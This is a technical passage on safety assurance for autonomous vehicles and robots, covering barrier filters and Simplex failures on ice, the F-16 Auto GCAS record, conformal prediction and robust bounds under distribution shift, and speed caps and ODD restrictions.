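Shielded training can also produce an agent that depends on its shield. If the robot never experiences an empty battery, it may never learn to save charge, and it could behave badly if someone removed the shield. Hobbs and colleagues write that the best way to include runtime assurance in training is an open research question.

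### What ice does to the guarantee

Suppose the car drives onto ice that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, but its filter still assumes 6 m/s². The backup brakes at 75 m as designed. When the car reaches the obstacle, its speed is

√(30² − 2 · 3 · 75) = √450 ≈ 21 m/s

The algebra in the proof is still correct, but on the edge of the supposed safe region, full braking now makes dh/dt −15 m/s instead of zero, so h starts to fall.

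The gentler barrier filter with γ = 0.5 would do somewhat better. It starts to brake at 135 m, and the car still hits the obstacle, at about 14 m/s. Braking early adds a useful margin, but the engineers chose it for comfort and can't count on it to prevent a crash.

The engineers can restore the guarantee by always assuming braking at 3 m/s². The Simplex backup then takes over at 30²/(2 · 3) = 150 m, and the car stops in time on the ice. On a dry road, this assumption causes needless interventions. For example, a main controller that planned to brake at 4.5 m/s² from 100 m would stop in time, but the backup overrides it at 150 m.

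Assuming half the braking also means the car must drive more slowly when it can't see far. With a clear view of only 75 m, its highest safe speed falls from 30 to 21 m/s. The reduction is about 29% for any viewing distance, because the safe speed is proportional to the square root of the braking deceleration.

Even braking at 3 m/s² may be too optimistic. If the ice allows only 1 m/s², the cautious car still reaches the obstacle at about 24 m/s. Designing for that case would limit the car to about 12 m/s when it can see 75 m ahead, even on dry roads. Few people would buy such a car, so in practice designers choose a "worst case" by weighing what could happen against what customers will tolerate.

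### Why a correct proof can fail to protect

The ice is an example of wrong dynamics. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a similar failure on real hardware. The researchers sent a Unitree GO2, a four-legged robot, over a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, at a target speed of 1 m/s. A wooden ramp covered in slippery plates sloped to one side and pushed the robot off its path. An ordinary barrier filter, which assumed no disturbance, consistently failed to keep the robot within the permitted area, as did the controller without any filter. A filter that allowed for the measured disturbances succeeded in four of five runs.

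This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only five runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The researchers had also measured the disturbances over 5,000 steps on the same course, so the experiment shows how much a correct model helps but not how well the filter would work on an unfamiliar floor.

A filter can also have the right dynamics but the wrong position for an obstacle. Suppose the car's cameras overestimate every distance by 10%. The backup then brakes when the obstacle is actually 68 m away, and the car hits it at 9 m/s. The proof also covered only cars that start with h at zero or above. In the earlier fog example, h is already −15 m when the lorry becomes visible, and even instant full braking leads to a crash at about 13 m/s.

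Dario and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings. For complex camera tasks, however, there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A verified backup controller may therefore rely on distance estimates from the same unverified network it is supposed to guard against.

Sometimes no safe action is left even though the model and the measurements are both right. A pedestrian may step out 20 m ahead of the car, or two safety rules may require opposite actions. ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, includes an architecture with several recovery functions, which might include separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. The standard's first version followed Simplex, and a later one also allows other kinds of filter.

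Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One modular design handles the more critical danger first, so the aircraft climbs and then crosses the boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop. A barrier filter can also face conflicting rules, which may leave it with no command that satisfies them all. It then needs a separate backup, which may only be able to reduce the damage.

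### Robust, adaptive and perception-aware filters

A robust control barrier function includes the disturbance w in the condition. For a system with the dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w, where u is the command, the filter looks for a command that satisfies

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every w in W

If the disturbance set W is a box, the filter only has to check its corners, because the expression changes linearly with the disturbance w. Two independent disturbances give 4 corners, but ten give 1,024. The guarantee holds only for disturbances inside the box.

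*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) removes the need to write down the dynamics. During training, an adversary searches for the most harmful disturbances while the system learns a value for each combination of state, command and disturbance. The mathematical result is for the exact value function, but a trained network only approximates it. Training also can't prepare the filter for disturbances the simulator can't produce. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) offers only a probabilistic guarantee, designed to hold even when the exact distribution is uncertain.

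Adaptive filters update their model during use, so they don't have to assume ice on a dry road. *LBA-CBF* (2026), for instance, proposes adapting rapidly by inferring the dynamics in parallel. But a correct estimate can still come too late. Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s, 100 m from an obstacle, when the road turns to ice. Its stopping distance grows from 75 m to 150 m, so h falls from 25 m to −50 m. Even if the filter recognises the new braking limit immediately, the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. An adaptive filter therefore has to leave room beforehand for the worst change it might meet, unless a temperature sensor or a report from another car warns it in time.

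*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes an architecture that also adapts the backup. It has several trusted controllers, works out a safe region for the current context and can switch between the controllers during a recovery. This gives the untrusted controller more freedom than a single region that has to suit every context. In path-following tests on mobile robots, the architecture maintained safety when the researchers injected faults, and it also protected a controller that had learned by imitation. These tests support the design for the faults the researchers chose, but an unforeseen fault could put the robot in a context that none of the backups suits.

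Perception-aware versions apply Simplex to what the vehicle senses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that extra copies of a component offer little protection against a design flaw, because all the copies share it. It recommends different algorithms or sensors, and lets the learned and trusted parts of perception cooperate. For example, a car could pair its camera network with a simple lidar check for any solid object in its lane. The check could make the car stop for a lorry without having to recognise it. It would help little in fog dense enough to blind both sensors, and it might make the car brake for a plastic bag.

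### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the Simplex principle to a human pilot. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into terrain, and 24 people died, according to a flight-test engineer quoted by DefenceTalk.

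In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An alert could not have saved him because he was unconscious, but the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

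The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre now. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as it determines the aircraft will clear the terrain. The system notifies the pilot when the manoeuvre begins and ends, and the pilot can interrupt it or start it by hand.

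The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots' acceptance depended on this order. The system therefore doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling. It also has an off switch and a setting for low flying, which uses smaller buffers and offers less protection.

Researchers ran a study in 1995 to decide how late the system should act. Pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and set the criterion at 1.5 s. An activation with less time left than that does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. An aircraft in a 45° dive at 400 knots descends about 220 m in 1.5 s, so this criterion leaves little room for errors in the map or the prediction.

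The makers and users of the system report a good record. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the company's Israeli chief executive as saying it saved at least that many of each. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably from an earlier date. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one in Alaska in June 2020 whose pilot had become disoriented.

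Each recorded save depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In two incidents in 2020, Auto GCAS engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. It still credits the system with saving both lives, which seems fair, since neither pilot was conscious when it engaged. But a count of saves leaves out needless activations and any crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL also states on its page that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the fatal F-16 accidents of this type, but that is a claim about capability, not a result measured in service.

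Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL, so it can't avoid a hill missing from the database. It doesn't activate when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, because the manoeuvre might make things worse. It also switches itself off if a supporting subsystem fails.

Older aircraft are harder to equip. An F-16V crashed into the sea off Taiwan in January 2026, before the air force had fitted Auto GCAS to its upgraded F-16s. The jets' analogue flight controls had delayed the work, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains. Taiwan's defence minister expected installation to begin by the end of 2026 and finish in 2027. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because a failed mission computer would have disabled Auto GCAS anyway. The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers,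 according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS works largely because its task suits runtime assurance. The terrain is fixed, engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and there is usually free air above the aircraft. A car must handle moving obstacles, uncertain grip and other traffic, and a sudden stop may cause a crash. The Auto GCAS record is good evidence that a late, simple override can save lives, but it is a weak basis for expecting the same approach to work on a crowded road.

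### Does the override itself surprise the user?

To the user, an override is a mode change that nobody commanded, a kind of event that has confused airline crews. Auto GCAS reduces this problem by acting so late that an alert pilot seldom experiences an override. Its roll and pull-up also match what pilots learn in training, which contributed to their positive view of the system. Still, one pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

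A disoriented pilot is harder to protect than an unconscious one. If the pilot has a false sense of which way is up, the aircraft's correct manoeuvre may feel like a malfunction, and the pilot can interrupt it. Designers have to weigh this risk against the danger that the aircraft makes a mistake the pilot can't stop.

Returning control to the learned controller can also cause unexpected behaviour. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition. Suppose the cautious car, whose filter is set for ice, brakes hard on a dry road. It slows faster than the filter predicted, so h rises above zero almost immediately. An unlatched system would then switch rapidly between braking and speeding up. A system that stays latched until the car has stopped avoids this, but leaves the car stationary 75 m short of the obstacle,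 perhaps in a live traffic lane.

Gradual intervention is more comfortable for passengers and gives the driver behind more time to react. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 brakes lightly at first, whereas a switch would go from no braking to 6 m/s² at once. But the filter intervenes earlier, at 135 m rather than 75 m, and overrides some plans that would have turned out well. Averaging the two controllers' commands to get the same smoothness is unsafe, as blending the two plans was for the car behind the delivery van.

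A smooth filter can also hide problems in the main controller, much as the autopilot on China Airlines 006 hid the effects of a failing engine. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often a safety system intervenes and how much it changes the commands. An operator who sees these figures during use could notice a learned controller getting worse on a wet road while the car still has room to stop.

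## What can statistics guarantee when the data change?

A safety filter protects a vehicle only from disturbances within the range its engineers assumed. Engineers often estimate that range from recorded data, which may come from a milder winter or another city. Statistical methods bound how often a system goes wrong, without needing a hard limit on every disturbance. The bound can extend to new conditions if the engineers can state how much the conditions may have changed.

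### Why a small shift can outweigh a small error rate

Take a loss L between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let P be the distribution of situations during testing and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability for any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The expected loss can't rise by more than this:

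E_Q[L] ≤ E_P[L] + TV(P, Q)

When L is always 0 or 1, "the system fails" is one of the events A, so its probability can't change by more than the largest change in any event's probability.

Suppose a system fails once in a million situations in testing, and the distance is 0.01. The bound on its failure rate in use is 0.010001, or about 1%, which is 10,000 times the tested rate. If the engineers reduced the tested rate to one in a billion, the bound would still be about 1%.

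This bound is pessimistic because a distance of 0.01 can mean that 1% of the situations in use are of a kind that never occurred in testing. The system might handle all of them or none, and the distance is the same either way. For the vehicle detector described earlier, a rise in fog from 0.5% to 50% of driving gives a distance of up to 0.495. The bound on its miss rate is then almost 50%, while the actual rate is about 10%.

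Engineers also need data from the new conditions to show that the distance is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a situation that makes up 1% of use, they need 299 independent samples. If the situation makes up one millionth of use, they need about three million.

### Learning in one domain and working in another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can accurately estimate total variation distance from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. It is also stricter than necessary, because it counts changes that make no difference to the model, such as a new style of litter bin. Their own bound for classifiers counts only differences that models of the chosen type can pick up. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

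ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error rate of model h in the source domain, where it was trained, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the target domain, where it is used. Two models of the chosen type may disagree at different rates in the two domains, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model of this type can achieve.

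If h* is the model that achieves λ, the proof takes three steps:

1. In the target domain, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. That disagreement is at most ½·d greater than their disagreement in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, they disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus as often as h* is wrong.

Developers can measure ε_S(h) on labelled source data and estimate d from unlabelled images of the new city. But λ depends on the correct answers in the target domain, which they don't have.

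The yellow kerbs from earlier show that λ can be large even when d is zero. Suppose they appear in 30% of images, and a city reverses their legal meaning. The images look the same as before, so d is zero. On those images, any model must be wrong under either the old rule or the new one, so λ is at least 30%. For a model with a source error of 1%, the bound is now at least 31%, but no one could detect the change from the new images alone. Assuming a small λ is reasonable for a similar city with the same traffic law, but not for a model of a car's motion when the road turns to ice.

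The sampling term is also a problem because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled images from each domain, this term alone adds about 68 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound can't give a useful number for them, though it still helps us understand what matters.

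### Planning for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts the possible shift into the planning problem. The planner doesn't trust a single distribution. It works with an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution the engineers consider possible, and picks the decision x with the best worst case:

min over x of [ max over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[loss(x, Z)] ]

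Z is the uncertain quantity, such as the wind. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes implausible ones, because very different distributions can share both. Many researchers now use the set of all distributions of Z within a radius r of the recorded data.

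They often measure the radius with the Wasserstein distance. If we picture a distribution as a pile of sand, this is the average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose the loss never changes by more than K for each unit of change in Z. K is then a Lipschitz constant of the loss, and for every distribution Q in the set

E_Q[loss] ≤ average loss in the data + r·K

For example, if a drone strays 0.5 m from its path on average in recorded winds, and each extra metre per second of wind adds at most 0.2 m, then with a radius of 2 m/s its average deviation is at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 m.

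The radius limits only the average change, so it allows nine flights in ten to have the usual wind while the tenth has 20 m/s more. The average error still stays within 0.9 m, but the drone could be an extra 4 m off course on that tenth flight. The bound also requires a loss without jumps. "Crashed or didn't crash" has no Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in the gap can turn one into the other. Such jumps are common in autonomous systems, as in the example of the planner behind the delivery van.

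A larger radius doesn't always produce a more cautious plan, either. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) describes cases in which the Lipschitz constant K is the same for every plan. The robust method then adds r·K to every plan's score, so the ranking stays the same. If every route the drone could take adds 0.2 m per metre per second, it flies the same route whatever the radius.

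### Who chooses the radius?

The radius has to cover two gaps, and more data can close only one of them. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate an allowance for the limited number of samples from an allowance η for the shift. They use a stricter version of the distance, which limits the largest movement instead of the average. For n samples of a quantity within a fixed interval, one valid sampling radius is

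r = (1/m)·√[ln(2/β)/(2n)]

where β is the permitted chance that the radius is too small, and m is a lower limit on the probability density anywhere in the interval. For a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1. At 95% confidence, one sample gives a radius of 1.36, which is wider than the whole interval. A thousand samples give 0.043 and 100,000 give 0.0043.

However, engineers seldom know m or similar constants, so they tune the radius, for example by trial on validation data. Long and colleagues warn that the guarantee for the true distribution then no longer follows. Other formulas for the radius have their own conditions. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that a well-known one requires light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. The log-normal curve used earlier for takeover times does not meet that condition.

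Long and colleagues suggest choosing η by using prior knowledge or extra validation data, or by trying a range of values to see what is lost by adding robustness. No amount of data from the old conditions can determine it. A drone operator could justify a value of η with several years of wind records from the new site, but not by showing that it makes the simulations look good.

### Conformal prediction on nine pedestrians

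Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a region that contains the truth with a stated probability. Suppose a car predicts where each pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers test it on nine pedestrians who weren't in the training data, and they sort the errors in metres:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4

They want a region that misses the pedestrian at most 20% of the time, so α = 0.2. With n calibration errors, the recipe is:

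1. Calculate (1 − α)(n + 1) and round up. Here, 0.8 × 10 = 8.
2. Take the error at that place in the sorted list. The eighth is 0.9 m.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

If the tenth pedestrian is like the other nine, the tenth error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the pedestrian is inside the circle. The argument works for any model, because a bad model gets a larger circle.

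The 80% guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every order of the ten errors is equally likely. If the tenth pedestrian is slipping on ice, the new error will probably be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Guaranteeing a small miss rate takes a lot of data. With nine errors and a target miss rate of 5% (α = 0.05), the circle's radius would have to be the tenth-smallest error. There are only nine, so the circle has to be infinite. A finite circle requires at least 19 errors for a 5% miss rate and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million.

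The 80% is also an average over possible sets of calibration pedestrians. With an unlucky set of nine, the car would use a circle that is too small every time. Long and colleagues therefore compare methods that add a confidence level for the calibration set itself. For a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the most efficient method needs at least 299 errors, and the crudest needs 15,178.

Like any error-rate bound, the 80% is an average over situations, so it can hold even if most of the regions are wrong in fog. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) explains that statisticians have proved no method can do much better for every input without further assumptions. For continuous inputs, such a method would have to give regions of infinite average size.

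### Weighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues propose a repair for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input doesn't. Each calibration error counts in proportion to

w(x) = (density of x in the new conditions) / (density of x in the old conditions)

In a test on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of new measurements when there was no shift. Changing the mix of inputs lowered its coverage to 82.2%, and using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

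In practice nobody knows the correct weights, but developers can estimate them using unlabelled data from the new conditions. They train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With estimated weights, coverage was 91.0%.

This is a good result for five input variables and a shift of a simple mathematical form, but a camera image has millions of values. Even with five variables, one type of classifier gave a probability of 100% that the input was new in about 2% of cases. This made the weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap it.

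Weighting also uses up data. Suppose that five out of 1,000 calibration images show fog, and that half the images in use will. Each foggy image then has a weight of 100 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here gives about 20. The thousand images are worth about as much as 20 images from the new conditions, and the result depends almost entirely on the five in fog. If none of the images showed fog, no weight could make up for it. *KMM-CP* (2026), on a more practical version of the method, still starts from the usual assumption that new inputs occur only where the old distribution could have produced them. Weighting can't help with ice either, if ice changes the right answer for the same input.

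### Forgetting old data

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't require anyone to know what kind of shift has happened. The engineers fix the weights in advance, for example by letting each observation count 1% less than the next more recent one. For independent data, the loss of coverage is at most

2 · Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · TV(Zᵢ, Z_new)

Here w̃ᵢ is observation i's share of the total weight, and the distance is between the distributions that observation and the new one were drawn from. The loss is small if the heavily weighted observations come from conditions similar to the present ones.

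If the data changed abruptly k observations ago and the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past, coverage falls short of its target by at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99 and a target of 90%, the bound guarantees nothing immediately after the change, about 53% coverage after 100 observations, and about 85% after 300.

Barber and colleagues compared three methods on simulated and real data, again with a target of 90%.

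| Data | Ordinary method | Older errors count less | Model also favours recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without a shift | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulation with two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity transfers in Australia | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

Forgetting works well in these tests and does little harm when nothing has changed. But the percentages are averages over the whole run, and the ordinary method's coverage dropped steeply just after each abrupt change. In a separate test on votes in the 2020 US presidential election, the ordinary method used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict counties in the rest of the country, and covered only 74.3% of them.

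Forgetting also rules out very small miss rates. With ρ = 0.99, all past observations together never weigh more than 99 new ones, so the region becomes infinite for any target miss rate below 1%. A car that must miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 can't adapt this quickly. The guarantee also shares a weakness with the total variation bound, because it adds the allowance for the shift to the target miss rate. An extra percentage point hardly matters when the target is 10%, but it makes a target of 0.001% meaningless. Barber and colleagues write that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new data bear no resemblance to the old.

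### Adjusting the target as errors arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the system correct itself. After each prediction it checks whether the region contained the truth, then changes the miss rate it uses for the next one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next region larger, while a success raises α_t slightly.

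Without any assumptions about the data, the share of misses over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof first shows that α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t falls below 0, the region becomes infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises. When α_t exceeds 1, the region is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Since every miss and every success moves α_t by a fixed amount, the number of misses can't get far from its target without pushing α_t out of that range.

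With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound after T predictions is 0.91/(0.01T) = 91/T, which is 0.091 after 1,000 predictions and 0.0091 after 10,000. If the target miss rate is 10%, the actual rate lies between 0.9% and 19.1% after 1,000 predictions, and between about 9.1% and 10.9% after 10,000.

These averages can hide a dangerous initial period. For example, conditions may change so much that every finite region misses while the system still bases its region sizes on old errors.

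| Prediction after the change | α_t | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.100 | Finite | Miss |
| 2nd | 0.091 | Slightly larger | Miss |
| 12th | 0.001 | Nearly the largest possible | Miss |
| 13th to 21st | −0.008 to 0 | Infinite | No miss |
| 22nd | 0.001 | Finite | Miss |

The system misses 12 times in a row and then once in every ten predictions. That is 110 misses in the first 1,000 predictions (11.0%) and 1,010 in the first 10,000 (10.1%), both comfortably within the bound. Yet the system makes no useful predictions after the change, because each of its regions is either wrong or infinite.

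At ten predictions a second, the first 12 misses take 1.2 s, during which a car at 30 m/s covers 36 m. The delay is longer if the car predicts a pedestrian's position one second ahead, because it can't check a prediction until that second is over and so produces ten wrong regions before the first correction. A change detector such as CUSUM addresses this period more directly because it can trigger braking.

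A larger γ shortens the run of misses but makes the regions fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 for their main test, on stock-market volatility, and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed near 90% even for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. But a run of 12 extra misses lowers average coverage over 500 days by only 2.4 percentage points, so a bad fortnight could go unnoticed even in this local measure. An investor may be able to absorb that, but many safe crossings don't make up for a pedestrian being hit once.

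*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the result a weaker guarantee that covers only the average over the data stream. Researchers have since published many refinements.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for robot policies

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a robot's whole policy instead of single predictions. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used such bounds to train robots for environments they had never seen:

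1. The developers collect N example environments, such as rooms with obstacles in different places.
2. Before using them, they choose a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies.
3. Training produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P.

If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples:

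expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the examples + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The KL divergence is large when training has moved the policies far from the prior, so it penalises a robot that has memorised the example rooms. The developers can calculate the whole right-hand side, and Majumdar and colleagues train the policies to minimise it.

Suppose the robot crashes in 5% of runs in 1,000 example rooms, with a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01. The square root is then about 0.097, so the robot crashes in at most about 15% of new rooms. With 100,000 rooms and the same crash rate and divergence, the limit is about 6%. The square root term shrinks only roughly as 1/√N, so this form of the bound is impractical for proving a crash rate of one in a million.

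Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a small Parrot Swing drone flying between obstacles. The "novel" environments in the title must come from the same distribution as the examples. They can include new arrangements of familiar obstacles, but not a room full of smoke. If the distribution of new rooms may differ from the original by a total variation distance of up to 0.05, the 15% in the example becomes 20%.

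### From a covered prediction to a safe robot

Even a correct guarantee for each prediction can be weak for a whole trip. With one prediction a second and a miss rate of 1%, a ten-minute drive contains six misses on average. The chance of any miss during the drive is at most the sum of the miss rates for its 600 predictions. To keep that sum to 1%, engineers need a miss rate of one in 60,000 per prediction, which requires at least 59,999 prediction errors measured during calibration. A miss doesn't always cause a collision, since the pedestrian may have stepped away from the car.

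The infinite regions in the adaptive example also occur in practice. *CoCoNav* (2026) tested a robot navigating a crowd with safety margins around pedestrians' predicted positions. After a distribution shift, adaptive conformal prediction repeatedly diverged until it reached the setting for infinite uncertainty, which leaves no path for a planner that has to avoid an infinite region.

Two variants with bounded margins both achieved a 100% success rate among eight pedestrians. On average, one took 28.8 s and 13.9 m to cross, and the other 29.5 s and 15.2 m. These results are encouraging, but a success rate is different from the coverage rate that conformal prediction guarantees. Even 100 successes in 100 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

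In robot studies that report the guaranteed quantity, a shift can move it far from the promised level. On unfamiliar tasks, one of the failure monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested raised over five times as many false alarms as its target allowed. The error was much smaller on the aerofoil data, where the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew its exact form.

Engineers can prepare for a shift by enlarging every region in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for a learned controller. The engineers assume a limit on the distance between old and new conditions and enlarge the predicted range of paths to match. The monitor then calculates the margin by which the worst path in that range would satisfy or break a safety rule. If the path would break the rule, a safety override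 takes control. This resembles a robust barrier filter, except that data determine most of the region. The distance limit is still an assumption, like η in the drone example.

Robots that operate among people also cause some of the shift themselves. Suppose engineers calibrate a cautious robot, find that small margins are enough, and let it drive closer to pedestrians. The pedestrians may step aside or stop, which they didn't do during calibration, so the prediction errors measured then no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this by combining step-by-step changes to the policy with a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand adversarial changes. Small steps help because people probably react less to a small change in the robot's behaviour than to a large one, but the engineers still need evidence of how strongly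 people react.

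## Do limits on where and when a system may operate hold in practice?

No statistical method can guarantee much about conditions that differ completely from the recorded ones, but a developer can keep the system out of those conditions. A robotaxi company can ban its cars from freeways, park them before a storm or slow them down in fog. These restrictions narrow the ODD, and a company can often impose them within hours, without retraining a model. Waymo imposed such restrictions several times in 2026, and its recall filings describe in some detail where they failed.

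### Geofences, weather limits and degraded modes

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the vehicle may not cross. Weather limits and speed caps set similar boundaries on rain, wind and speed. In a degraded mode, the system keeps operating with reduced abilities after something gets worse. For example, a car with a dirty camera might drive more slowly and stop changing lanes.

All of these restrictions limit a system's exposure to conditions it may handle badly. If a car never drives through floodwater, it doesn't matter how badly it would perform there. But the car or its operators must recognise the boundary in time, and the car must then do something safe.

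| Restriction | Information it depends on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Position and a current map | A police detour leads across the boundary |
| Weather limit | Local weather for the whole trip | The water arrives before the warning |
| Speed cap | Visibility and grip | The car overestimates how far ahead it can detect obstacles |
| Degraded mode | Which ability is impaired, and how badly | The remaining abilities are not enough for the situation |

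### Calculating a speed cap

In the fog example, the car had to slow to about 21 m/s to stop within the 60 m it could see. To find the exact cap, engineers set the stopping distance equal to the visible distance D:

v·t + v²/(2a) = D

Solving this for the speed gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aD)

With a reaction time of 1 s, braking at 6 m/s² and 60 m of visibility, a vehicle can stop within the distance it can see at speeds up to v = −6 + √756 ≈ 21.5 m/s, or 77 km/h.

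| Visibility | Cap with braking at 6 m/s² | Cap with braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 29.2 m/s | 21.7 m/s |
| 60 m | 21.5 m/s | 16.2 m/s |
| 30 m | 13.9 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 6.5 m/s | 5.3 m/s |

The speed cap depends on an accurate visibility estimate. If the car estimates visibility at 60 m when it is really 45 m, it drives at 21.5 m/s and hits a stationary lorry at about 13 m/s. The car must also slow to the cap before it enters the fog. From 30 m/s, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about 110 m, so the car must detect the fog bank from outside.

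The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. If another car is approaching in the same lane at the same speed, each car must stop within half the visible distance, so the maximum speed with 60 m of visibility is 13.9 m/s.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives developers a common structure for describing an operational design domain (ODD). They list the scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A regulator can then compare two systems, but even a complete description can contain limits that the car can't measure.

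ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as fog in front of a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, if necessary by restricting the operational design domain (ODD), and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

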